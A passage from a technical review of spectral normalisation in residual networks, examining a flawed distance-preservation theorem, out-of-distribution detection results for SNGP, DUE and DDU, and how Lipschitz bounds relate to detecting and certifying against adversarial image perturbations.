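The theorem is false as stated, which a row of four pixels is enough to show. Let $x = (3, 3, 3, -1)$ and $x' = (0, 0, 0, 0)$, and let the low band contain only the average brightness. The difference between the two rows has four frequency components, of sizes 8, 4, 4 and 4, and the 8 belongs to the average, so the low band dominates. Let the branch be

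$$g(x) = -\tfrac{8}{9}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) ,$$

which has a Lipschitz constant of 8/9. The average of $x$ is 2. The ReLU turns $x$ into (3, 3, 3, 0), whose average is 2.25, so the branch contributes an average of −2. The output of the block therefore has an average of 0, exactly like the output for $x'$, and the low-frequency difference has vanished.

In this example, the ReLU increased the low-frequency difference from 2 to 2.25, which contradicts the supporting lemma. The lemma's proof wrongly replaces the frequency components with their magnitudes before combining them. This discards their signs, or more generally their phases, which can cause components to reinforce one another in the low band and partly cancel elsewhere, as they do here.

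A weaker statement does hold, and it needs no assumption about the ReLU. Let $r$ be the length of the low-frequency part of the difference divided by the length of the whole difference. The branch can change the low-frequency part by at most $\alpha\,\|x - x'\|$, so

$$\|H f(x) - H f(x')\| \;\ge\; \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{r}\right)\|Hx - Hx'\| .$$

This gives a positive minimum whenever $\alpha < r$. For the four pixels, $r$ is about 0.76. A branch with $\alpha = 0.5$ must therefore preserve at least a third of the low-frequency difference, but at $\alpha = 8/9$ the bound is negative and total loss is possible. The idea that coarse differences survive best holds for small $\alpha$, but not for every branch with a constant below 1, let alone for caps of 3 or 6.

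Even the original theorem covers only one block at a time. It extends to a whole network only if the low band dominates the difference between the feature maps at every stage, not just between the input pictures. Smith and colleagues say they can't prove this condition, and their experiments show that it doesn't always hold. Their argument also stops at the last feature map. A standard network then averages that map, which removes every frequency but the lowest, so two pictures whose last feature maps differ can still end up with the same 640 features.

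### What the measurements found

Smith and colleagues trained wide residual networks with caps from 0.9 to 9 and without any cap. They used a small network for MNIST and FashionMNIST, with 25 training runs per setting, and a much larger one for CIFAR-10, with five. To match the theory more closely, they moved batch normalisation from the branches to the spaces between blocks, and used BlurPool instead of the usual convolution on the skip connection of a shrinking block. Batch normalisation can still shrink distances in its new position, but a test of the branches doesn't detect this.

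They used pairs of pictures from the datasets to test whether each branch reduces low-frequency distances, the step the theorem needs. The table gives the average share of cases that passed, at the block where it was lowest.

| Cap | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
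| None | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

On FashionMNIST, networks with caps below 1 never violated the condition, and the others satisfied it in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the block. The authors take this as strong support for their account and describe violations as fairly rare. On MNIST, however, the first block violated the condition in 31 to 45 per cent of cases on average when the cap was 3 or more, or when there was no cap, with wide variation between training runs.

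The results for unconstrained networks are the more serious problem for the idea that spectral normalisation preserves distances. These networks passed about as often as those with caps of 3 to 9, and on CIFAR-10 they passed every time. A cap below 1 made a clear difference only in the first block on MNIST and, to a lesser extent, in some blocks on FashionMNIST. In this test, the caps that people use had no consistent benefit over having no cap.

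The perfect score below 1 may also be partly automatic. The paper gives two formulas for the test. In one, the filter acts on the branch's output. In the other, it acts on the pictures before they enter the branch, so any branch with a Lipschitz constant below 1 must pass, whatever it does to low frequencies.

A branch can pass even if its block preserves little distance. For example, a branch that cancels 99 per cent of a low-frequency difference passes, but the block preserves only 1 per cent of that difference. A branch can also fail when its block doesn't shrink any distances, as $9x$ does in the earlier example.

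The theorem's premise held much less often than its conclusion. On FashionMNIST, low frequencies dominated in 86 per cent of the input pictures, but in only 18 to 54 per cent of the feature maps inside the network. Smith and colleagues plausibly infer that domination is a stricter condition than necessary. But because the premise failed so often, their theorem, even if it were correct, wouldn't explain most of the cases in which distances shrank as predicted. Networks with large caps often violated the condition early in training and satisfied it later, and Smith and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for this.

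They also measured how well the same networks detected unfamiliar pictures. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those without spectral normalisation did best on average. With CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, the AUROC was 0.902 without a cap, 0.892 to 0.897 with caps of 3 to 9, and 0.868 to 0.873 with caps below 1. The differences between no cap and the large caps are within or close to the variation between runs, but the small caps did worse by more than that variation. With SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the AUROC was 0.956 without a cap and 0.917 to 0.941 with one, though these results varied more. The caps that came closest to meeting the theorem's conditions didn't produce better detectors on these data.

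### Searching for pictures that collide

Tests on existing pictures can miss collisions that are rare in the dataset. Smith and colleagues therefore turned the null-space argument into a search. Computing the full null space at every step would be too slow for a large network, so they use a shortcut that needs only one gradient per step:

1. Start from a picture, record its features and alter the picture slightly.
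2. Choose a random direction in which to change the picture.
3. Compute the direction that would most rapidly increase the distance between the current features and the recorded ones, and remove that component from the random direction.
4. Take a small step in what remains, and repeat from step 2.

The picture moves away from the original while its features stay at nearly the same distance from the recorded ones. Because the steps have a finite length, small errors accumulate and the features slowly move too. Limiting the random directions to low or high frequencies allows a direct test of the theory.

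CIFAR-10 pictures were moved a distance of about 4.47, or a typical change of 0.08 in each of the 3,072 colour values on the network's scale. The table gives the resulting distance between the features.

| Cap | Any frequency | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
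| None | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A strict cap made collisions somewhat harder to produce. With a cap of 0.9, the features moved about a third further than with no cap. With a cap of 6 they moved only about 6 per cent further, and with a cap of 9 they moved less than with no cap. These comparisons are rough, because one network may spread all its features more widely than another, and the table doesn't compare these distances with those between unrelated pictures.

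The comparison between frequencies doesn't have this weakness, because it uses the same network each time, and its result goes against the theory. Low-frequency changes moved the features least at every cap, when they should have moved them most if networks preserved coarse differences best. Smith and colleagues conclude that their theorem doesn't apply to the pictures the search finds, because low frequencies don't dominate the differences between those pictures' feature maps.

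To check this, they placed a low-pass filter after every residual block, which forces the low band to dominate. The search could then no longer find low-frequency changes that left the features almost unmoved, but it could still find high-frequency ones. The experiment supports the link between domination and preserved distances, but they report that the filters greatly reduced accuracy. They leave open whether a less restrictive design could achieve the same effect.

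Collisions found by such a search don't show how often ordinary unfamiliar pictures collide. A developer needs suitable test data to measure that. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) treats the bi-Lipschitz condition as a design goal and recommends spectral normalisation of every layer as a fairly simple way to pursue it. It also proposes withholding a section of the training data and checking that the finished network doesn't map it onto the representations of the data it was trained on. This test can expose a collapse that no theorem rules out, but only for the kind of unfamiliar input that the developer withheld.

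## How much does spectral normalisation improve out-of-distribution detection?

In image networks, adding or removing spectral normalisation usually changes the AUROC for out-of-distribution detection by about 0.01 or less. SNGP and DDU often detect out-of-distribution images better than an ordinary network, but most of that advantage comes from their output layer or uncertainty score and remains without spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation alone had larger effects in the first SNGP experiments, but the same group did not reproduce them two years later. It also had a larger effect in a text classifier to which the theorem about residual blocks doesn't apply.

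### How well the complete methods detect unfamiliar inputs

In most of these experiments, researchers train a network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and take the out-of-distribution (OOD) images from another dataset. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, is called far OOD because its images look quite unlike the training images. The other CIFAR dataset is called near OOD and is harder to detect, because its images are of the same kind and some of its classes are related to the training classes. The usual baseline is a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random initialisations.

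In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on a 28-layer wide residual network and averaged the results over ten training runs. They reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags. A perfect detector has an AUPR of 1, and a random one has an AUPR equal to the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test data. AUPR values therefore aren't comparable with AUROC values, for which a random detector scores 0.5. After training on CIFAR-10, SNGP reached 0.990 on SVHN and 0.905 on CIFAR-100, against 0.964 and 0.888 for an ensemble of ten ordinary networks. SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per picture, compared with 38.10 for the ensemble.

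Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 using AUROC. SNGP still beat the ensemble on SVHN, by 0.960 to 0.947 after training on CIFAR-10 and by 0.846 to 0.812 after training on CIFAR-100. But the ensemble won the near-OOD tests this time, by 0.914 to 0.902 after training on CIFAR-10 and by 0.814 to 0.798 after training on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of SNGP networks did best in three of the four tests, so the two approaches can complement each other.

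SNGP was also tested on CLINC, a dataset of chatbot requests that covers 150 services and includes 1,500 requests that none of them can handle. With BERT as the feature extractor, SNGP detected these out-of-scope requests with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with 0.897 for ordinary BERT and 0.964 for an ensemble of ten BERT models.

For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.958 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, averaged over five runs. An ordinary wide residual network reached 0.932, SNGP 0.940 and an ensemble of five 0.967. The ensemble's lead of 0.009 over DUE could be due to chance, because the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.007. On the medical treatment benchmark, DUE's error was 0.48 and that of an ensemble of five was 0.76 when each method referred its most uncertain 10 per cent of cases to an expert. On a harder version, where the test patients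 differ from the training patients and the methods referred half the cases, DUE's error was 1.05 and the ensemble's was 1.19.

In *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) compared SNGP and DDU on the same trained network, a 28-layer wide residual network with spectral normalisation. The table gives each method's AUROC with its standard deviation across ten runs. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

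| Method | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.897 ± 0.003 | 0.935 ± 0.025 | 0.828 ± 0.002 | 0.840 ± 0.014 |
| SNGP | 0.894 ± 0.003 | 0.932 ± 0.031 | 0.796 ± 0.011 | 0.740 ± 0.026 |
| DDU | 0.890 ± 0.005 | 0.986 ± 0.004 | 0.541 ± 0.026 | 0.707 ± 0.024 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.916 ± 0.001 | 0.970 ± 0.004 | 0.807 ± 0.002 | 0.823 ± 0.013 |

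After training on CIFAR-10, DDU was excellent on SVHN but slightly worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-100. After training on CIFAR-100, it fell almost to chance on Tiny ImageNet, where softmax reached 0.828. Steger and colleagues suggest that near-OOD images share features with the training data, so their feature density is high. This doesn't explain DDU's poor result on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100's shortage of training images per class may also matter, because it makes DDU's covariance estimates unreliable. SNGP did worse than softmax in both CIFAR-100 columns, but on texture images it reached 0.967 and softmax reached 0.785.

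Results for the same method also vary between papers. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, SNGP leads an ordinary network by 0.014 in the 2022 SNGP paper and by 0.008 in the DUE paper, but trails it by 0.003 in the table above. The ordinary network's score ranges from 0.932 to 0.946 across these three comparisons. An effect of 0.01 is therefore hard to establish by comparing figures from different papers, and has to be tested with and without the cap in a single experiment.

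### SNGP with and without the cap

Liu and colleagues tested this by training four versions of each network, with either an ordinary softmax layer or a Gaussian process layer, and with or without spectral normalisation. The table gives the AUROC of each version over ten runs.

| Training data and unfamiliar data | Softmax, no cap | Softmax, cap | Gaussian process, no cap | Gaussian process, cap (SNGP) |
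|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 ± 0.005 | 0.945 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.006 | 0.960 ± 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 ± 0.001 | 0.894 ± 0.002 | 0.902 ± 0.002 | 0.902 ± 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 ± 0.020 | 0.798 ± 0.023 | 0.835 ± 0.021 | 0.846 ± 0.019 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 ± 0.001 | 0.793 ± 0.003 | 0.797 ± 0.001 | 0.798 ± 0.001 |
| CLINC, out-of-scope requests | 0.897 ± 0.01 | 0.922 ± 0.02 | 0.941 ± 0.01 | 0.969 ± 0.01 |

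On images, adding spectral normalisation to a softmax network changed the AUROC by between −0.002 and +0.001. Adding it to a Gaussian process network changed the AUROC by −0.004, 0, +0.011 and +0.001. The largest gain, 0.011 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, is about half the variation between runs.

The output layer made a bigger difference. Without spectral normalisation, replacing softmax with a Gaussian process raised the AUROC by 0.018, 0.009, 0.036 and 0.002. The Gaussian process layer accounts for all of SNGP's advantage over the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and about three quarters of it on CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

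Even the choice of score mattered more than the cap. The figures in the table use the largest class probability as the score. Switching to the Dempster-Shafer score, which depends on the overall size of the logits, raised SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.960 to 0.984.

Spectral normalisation appeared to matter much more in the 2020 experiments. The next table gives the AUPR that Liu and colleagues measured for the same four versions, again over ten runs. They report a spread of 0.01 for nearly every entry.

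| Training data and unfamiliar data | Softmax, no cap | Softmax, cap | Gaussian process, no cap | Gaussian process, cap (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.781 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.835 | 0.859 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.801 |

With a Gaussian process layer, the cap raised the AUPR in every row, by 0.014 to 0.055. With softmax, it made no difference after training on CIFAR-100 but seemed to raise the AUPR on CIFAR-10 against SVHN by 0.193. That gain is probably due more to an unusually low baseline score than to the cap, because every other method in the comparison scored at least 0.960, including an ordinary network that kept dropout on during prediction and averaged ten passes.

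The two papers use different measures and scores, but that can't fully explain the discrepancy, because they also differ on a measure they share, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In the 2020 paper, adding the cap to the Gaussian process network almost halved this error on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, from 0.175 to 0.090. In the 2022 paper, the error was 0.100 without the cap and 0.099 with it. On CIFAR-100, the cap reduced the error from 0.166 to 0.117 in the 2020 paper, but in the 2022 paper the error was 0.059 without the cap and 0.060 with it.

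By 2022, the Gaussian process network without spectral normalisation had become much better, which left little for spectral normalisation to improve. The training must also have changed, because the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 72.9 to 79.0 per cent. Spectral normalisation may have compensated for a weakness in the earlier set-up, for example in how the output layer was tuned. The later results are the better guide to what it adds to a well-trained network.

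### The text classifier

In the 2022 experiments, spectral normalisation improved detection more for BERT than for any image network. It raised the AUROC on out-of-scope requests by 0.025 with softmax and by 0.028 with a Gaussian process. The 0.028 gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The 2020 paper reports the same figures, so both papers describe the same experiment.

The effect on AUPR was less consistent. It rose from 0.831 to 0.880 with the Gaussian process but fell from 0.757 to 0.733 with softmax. AUROC and AUPR can move in opposite directions because AUPR depends heavily on the inputs with the highest scores. A few ordinary requests among those inputs lower precision sharply, even if the overall ranking improves.

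These gains are poor evidence that the cap preserves distances, since it was applied only to BERT's pooler, which the theorem doesn't cover. The cap also improved the Gaussian process model on familiar requests, raising accuracy from 95.9 to 96.6 per cent and reducing calibration error from 0.075, three times that of ordinary BERT, to 0.014. The uncapped version may have trained badly, in which case the cap helped by improving training.

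### One residual network with three settings

Steger and colleagues ran a broader test, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without spectral normalisation, with a cap of 3 and with a cap of 7. They applied several uncertainty methods to each version. Their own method keeps a trained network fixed and replaces its last layer with ten linear layers. These are trained to match the labels on familiar pictures and to give different predictions from one another on a separate set of unlabelled pictures. If their predictions differ on a new input, this suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

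The table gives the AUROC averaged over five runs. "Laplace" means a normal distribution over the last layer's weights, and "ten last layers" is the proposed method without the unlabelled pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-100: no cap | c = 3 | c = 7 | SVHN: no cap | c = 3 | c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.885 | 0.945 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| DDU | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
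| SNGP | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 0.863 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.883 | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Ten last layers | 0.887 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.936 | 0.931 | 0.937 |
| Ten last layers, disagreeing on Tiny ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Ten last layers, disagreeing on CIFAR-100 | 0.912 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.905 | 0.908 | 0.905 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.940 |

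A cap of 3 changed the plain network's AUROC from 0.8839 to 0.8843 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.9451 to 0.9410 on SVHN. The researchers also tested Tiny ImageNet, photographs of places, textures and random noise. Excluding SNGP, the largest change on any of the six datasets was a loss of 0.017, for the Laplace method on noise with a cap of 3, and no other change exceeded 0.012. The plain network's accuracy stayed between 95.04 and 95.06 per cent.

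The paper reports no spread for these results, but its wide residual network gives an idea of the noise. For that network, the AUROC of softmax entropy had a standard deviation of 0.003 on CIFAR-100 and 0.025 on SVHN. If the ResNet-18 varies as much, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.002 on CIFAR-100 and 0.016 on SVHN. A true effect of 0.01 would be obvious on CIFAR-100 but could easily be missed on SVHN. The CIFAR-100 figures are therefore good evidence that spectral normalisation made almost no difference to the plain network, while the SVHN figures are weak evidence either way.

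Spectral normalisation raised DDU's AUROC on SVHN by 0.010 to 0.012. DDU's score varied much less between runs on the wide network, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so this gain may be real. Changing the network had a much larger effect. With the same method, the AUROC was 0.939 for a ResNet-50 and 0.986 for the wide residual network.

The experiment also shows that DDU's advantage on textures came from its density score, not from spectral normalisation. Replacing softmax entropy with feature density raised the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.956 without a cap, and from 0.902 to 0.956 with a cap of 3.

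SNGP is the exception. With a cap of 3, its AUROC rose by 0.020 on CIFAR-100, 0.041 on Tiny ImageNet, 0.072 on SVHN and 0.055 on noise, and fell by 0.010 on places and 0.021 on textures. Most of these changes are too large to be chance if the ResNet-18 varies about as much as the wide network. With a cap of 7, SNGP did almost exactly as well as with no cap.

The difference between caps of 3 and 7 may not come from how well they preserve distances. Steger and colleagues placed every single-network method on the same trained feature extractor, so if a cap of 3 had spread familiar and unfamiliar pictures further apart, DDU's results should have improved too. They hardly moved on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and textures. The cap may have changed the overall scale of the features, which affects SNGP's fixed kernel but not DDU's fitted Gaussians. The runs may also have been set up differently. The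 2022 SNGP experiment found no comparable gain on a wide residual network.

The general lack of effect has two plausible causes. Caps of 3 and 7 may rarely have reduced a layer's spectral norm. Batch normalisation could also undo much of the restriction, because Steger and colleagues capped the convolutions, as DDU does. Measuring the layers' spectral norms in the trained networks would help to distinguish these causes.

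### Skip connections or spectral normalisation?

The most dramatic comparison in favour of the constraint comes from van Amersfoort and colleagues. They trained two earlier methods that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, SV-DKL and GPDNN, each on two feature extractors. One was VGG-19, which has no skip connections and was trained without spectral normalisation, and the other was a wide residual network with both. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN over five runs was as follows.

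| Method | VGG-19, no cap | Wide residual network, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 ± 0.001 | 0.959 ± 0.001 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 ± 0.004 | 0.958 ± 0.005 |

On VGG-19, SV-DKL did no better than chance, although it classified 93.6 per cent of the familiar pictures correctly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues conclude that constraints on the feature extractor are crucial. Their experiment supports this for the combination of architecture and cap, but doesn't show how much each contributes. In the same paper, an ordinary wide residual network with softmax and no cap reached 0.932, well above both VGG-19 results. This suggests that the architecture accounts for much of the improvement.

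The output layer also matters. GPDNN and SV-DKL both used VGG-19, yet their results differ by 0.378. Each method trains the features and the Gaussian process together, so their features may have collapsed to different degrees.

Steger and colleagues compared architectures on Dirty-MNIST, which adds ambiguous examples to the MNIST digits. The out-of-distribution images were clothing, Japanese characters and letters from many other alphabets. Only the ResNet-18 had skip connections and spectral normalisation. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing these images from clear digits, averaged over five runs.

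| Network | Softmax entropy | SNGP | DDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.979 | 0.966 | 0.841 |
| VGG-11 | 0.986 | 0.968 | 0.974 |
| VGG-16 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.978 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.998 |

DDU improved with the residual network, as one would expect if that network's features had collapsed less. SNGP is also designed to rely on features staying apart, but it did worst on the residual network and worse than softmax on all four networks. Keeping features apart therefore doesn't help every detector that is supposed to measure distance.

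Separating the effects of skip connections and the cap would require training networks with neither, with each alone and with both. The experiments described above cover three of these cases. Residual networks do about equally well with and without a cap, and networks with neither often do worse. The experiments don't cover networks with a cap but no skip connections, for which the theory predicts no benefit.

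On this evidence, skip connections or some other feature of residual networks is more likely than spectral normalisation to have caused the improvement. Steger and colleagues similarly conclude that residual connections alone are often enough. They add that Mukhoti and colleagues also found little difference in their own ablation of DDU.

### Larger images and tighter caps

Liu and colleagues trained the four SNGP variants on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 but compared only their accuracy and calibration, so the experiment leaves open whether spectral normalisation helps to detect unfamiliar objects at this scale. Accuracy stayed between 76.0 and 76.4 per cent, so SNGP can handle 1,000 classes without becoming less accurate. With softmax, spectral normalisation raised the calibration error on clean pictures from 0.032 to 0.079 but lowered it on corrupted ones from 0.103 to 0.074. With a Gaussian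 process, it lowered the error slightly, from 0.017 to 0.013 on clean pictures and from 0.049 to 0.045 on corrupted ones.

The tests above that compare out-of-distribution image detection with and without spectral normalisation all use convolutional networks trained on small images. Their results may not apply to vision transformers, because attention can stretch distances without limit however tightly the weights are capped. The BERT experiment doesn't show whether the results carry over, because it left the attention layers uncapped.

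A cap of 3 or more is also too loose to test the theory. Smith and colleagues came closer to testing it by using caps below 1. These caps made detection on CIFAR-10 worse, perhaps because a tight cap also restricts what the network can learn.

The small effect of the cap is convenient for anyone who already has a trained residual network, because retraining with spectral normalisation takes a full training run. DDU's density needs only one pass through the training data, and the ten last layers need only a short additional training. Steger and colleagues conclude that such methods can be added to pretrained residual networks that never had a cap. Their results support this for small photographs, as long as one also checks the chosen score on unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, where DDU sometimes did much worse than softmax.

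## Does the constraint help to detect adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is one designed to make a model give a wrong output. Most research concerns small changes to a picture that a person would barely notice but that alter the network's prediction. With a tight Lipschitz bound, one can prove that no sufficiently small change will alter the prediction. But the bound also makes such changes harder to detect with distance-aware scores, because it keeps the altered picture's features close to those of the original. Few experiments isolate the effect of spectral normalisation on detection. In one direct test of SNGP, changes of at most about four brightness levels out of 255 cut the share of unfamiliar pictures it rejected from 90 to 2 per cent.

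### Two opposite failures

Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish two ways a classifier can go wrong. It is too sensitive if its prediction changes in response to a change that leaves the picture's content intact. It is too invariant if its features or prediction stay the same when a change turns the picture into something else, as with the colliding pictures in the earlier search.

A synthetic problem with two spheres in 100 dimensions, of radius 1 and radius 10, demonstrates excessive invariance. An invertible network learned to tell the spheres apart with 100 per cent accuracy, yet any point on the inner sphere could be moved to the outer one without changing the prediction. The move did change the network's final vector, but in entries that the classifier did not use.

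The upper side of the bi-Lipschitz bound limits the features' sensitivity to input changes and the lower side limits their invariance, but the classifier can still be too sensitive or too invariant. A tiny change in features can move an input across a nearby class boundary, and the output layer can ignore a feature change that the lower bound guarantees.

Both bounds also measure change by pixel distance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues describe a conflict that this creates. Suppose the smallest change that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 has size 2, while another legible version of the same 3 lies at distance 4. A classifier that keeps its prediction for all changes up to size 4 will label the 5 as a 3, but one that keeps it only for changes below 2 may misclassify the other 3. They prove that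 finding a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this conflict on an MNIST classifier. For 87 per cent of the test digits, it was formally certified to keep its correct prediction when every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered digits within that limit, aiming to make people read them as different digits. The classifier agreed with the human readers on 60 per cent of the digits altered by a program and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. The certificate was valid, but the label it guaranteed was no longer correct. Jacobsen (2019) reports in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that classifiers trained to resist small changes were more vulnerable to such inputs than undefended ones.

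### How small a change the bound rules out

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derive a guarantee for individual inputs from the upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the map from input to logits, and let the margin $m$ be the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit.

If the input changes by $\delta$, the correct logit changes by some amount $a$ and a rival logit by some amount $b$. All the logit changes together form a vector of length at most $K\|\delta\|$, so $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ can't exceed that either. The gap between the two logits changes by $a - b$, and

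$$|a - b| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,K\,\|\delta\| .$$

The gap is at least $m$ to begin with, so no rival can overtake the correct class as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K} .$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the correct logit falls by as much as the rival rises.

With a margin of 2 and $K = 1$, no change smaller than 1.41 can alter the prediction. Twelve residual blocks with $\alpha = 0.1$ stretch distances by a factor of at most 3.14. If the output matrix that follows them has a spectral norm of 1, the guaranteed radius for the same margin is 0.45. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the bound on stretching rises to 2,213 and the radius falls to 0.0006. The smallest possible change to a stored picture is one brightness level in one colour value, or 1/255 ≈ 0.004, so this guarantee covers no altered picture. A cap of 6 on each layer of a two-layer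 branch allows $\alpha = 36$, which raises the bound for 12 blocks to about $7 \times 10^{18}$.

Only the ratio of $m$ to $K$ matters. If a cap halves $K$ but also halves the margins, the guarantee doesn't improve.

In a small network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues could guarantee a median radius of only 0.012, although the smallest successful changes they found had a median size of 0.97. The layer-by-layer bound on $K$ alone contributed a factor of 40 to this eightyfold gap. They then trained the network with a method that adds $\sqrt{2}\,rK$ to every wrong logit, where $r$ is the desired radius, so the network needs a correspondingly larger margin to get the same loss. This raised the median guaranteed radius to 1.02.

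They also attacked 16-layer wide residual networks trained on SVHN. The table gives the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly at each size of change to the image, measured by Euclidean distance.

| Training method | No attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3 | 72.4 | 21.0 | 2.0 |
| Penalty on spectral norms | 98.3 | 73.7 | 20.4 | 1.4 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4 | 86.9 | 55.1 | 17.7 |

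Penalising large spectral norms worked about as well as weight decay, which discourages large weights. A penalty isn't a hard cap, but the result is a reason not to assume that smaller spectral norms make a network resistant to adversarial inputs. Tsuzuku and colleagues say their own method has the advantages of enlarging the margins and accounting for batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of the other penalties.

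*LipSSD* (2026) cites a finding that a hard cap on every layer also weakens the gradients. The paper instead uses orthonormalised layers, whose singular values all equal 1, to build a network that locates objects in images, and tests how well it withstands attacks. Like the SVHN experiment, this test concerns resistance to attacks, not their detection.

### Why a small attack looks familiar

If the feature extractor stretches distances by a factor of at most $L_2$, a change of size $\varepsilon$ in the input moves the features by at most $L_2\,\varepsilon$. Take the earlier Gaussian process with one training point, whose variance is 0.09 at that point and close to 1 far away. With $L_2 = 3.14$, an attack of size 0.1 on the training point moves its features by at most 0.31 and raises the variance to at most 0.18. The altered input therefore still looks familiar to the model, and a smaller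 $L_2$ would lower the maximum variance further.

Detection by distance can work if the network stretches the attack much more than ordinary differences between images, which the loose Lipschitz bounds used for image networks allow. It also depends on the direction in which the attack moves the features. Suppose the features of a class have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. An attack that moves an input's features by 0.1 from the class mean in the first direction lowers the log density of a fitted Gaussian by 0.005. In the second direction, the same movement is ten standard deviations and lowers the log density by 50.

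DDU fits such Gaussians, so it could detect the second movement. The kernel in SNGP and DUE treats all directions alike, so it would barely change with either movement. This is an argument for DDU's score more than for spectral normalisation. If a cap only shrinks all the features, the fitted variances shrink with them and the score detects the attack equally well.

An attacker who knows the detector can look for a change that alters the prediction while keeping the density high. A low-variance direction helps the defender only if every successful attack has to move along it.

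### Earlier density detectors

Researchers tried this kind of score on adversarial inputs before DDU. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) combined the density of the training data in the last hidden layer with an uncertainty estimate from dropout, and reported an AUROC of 0.926. In 2018 Lee and colleagues proposed a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance. Wizwand's results page *Adversarial Attack Detection on SVHN known attack 1.0 (test)* lists its AUROC with a residual network as 0.922 to 0.996 over four types of attack, compared with 0.662 to 0.897 for a detector that combined density and uncertainty. The label "known attack" means the detector could be tuned on the type of attack it would face, which a real defender can't count on.

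High scores against a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence that a detector works. Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that they had bypassed ten detection methods. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes one of these failures, in which a statistical test that had separated adversarial from clean examples missed those made with Carlini and Wagner's own attack.

Some attacks evade density scores without being designed to. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a comparison of eight detectors, found that a combination of density and uncertainty easily caught two common attacks on small colour photographs but was mediocre or poor against others. Attacks that transferred between networks kept a high density and a low uncertainty. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and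 colleagues (2026) review three families of detectors that lack formal guarantees and raise the same objection to all three.

### Attacks on SNGP and DUE

Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested distance-aware methods directly, but their attacker had a different goal. It altered unfamiliar pictures, which the models had mostly rejected, to make the models confident about them. The attacker had full access to each model, including its uncertainty method, and changed each picture in ten small steps that raised the model's confidence in the class it already rated most likely.

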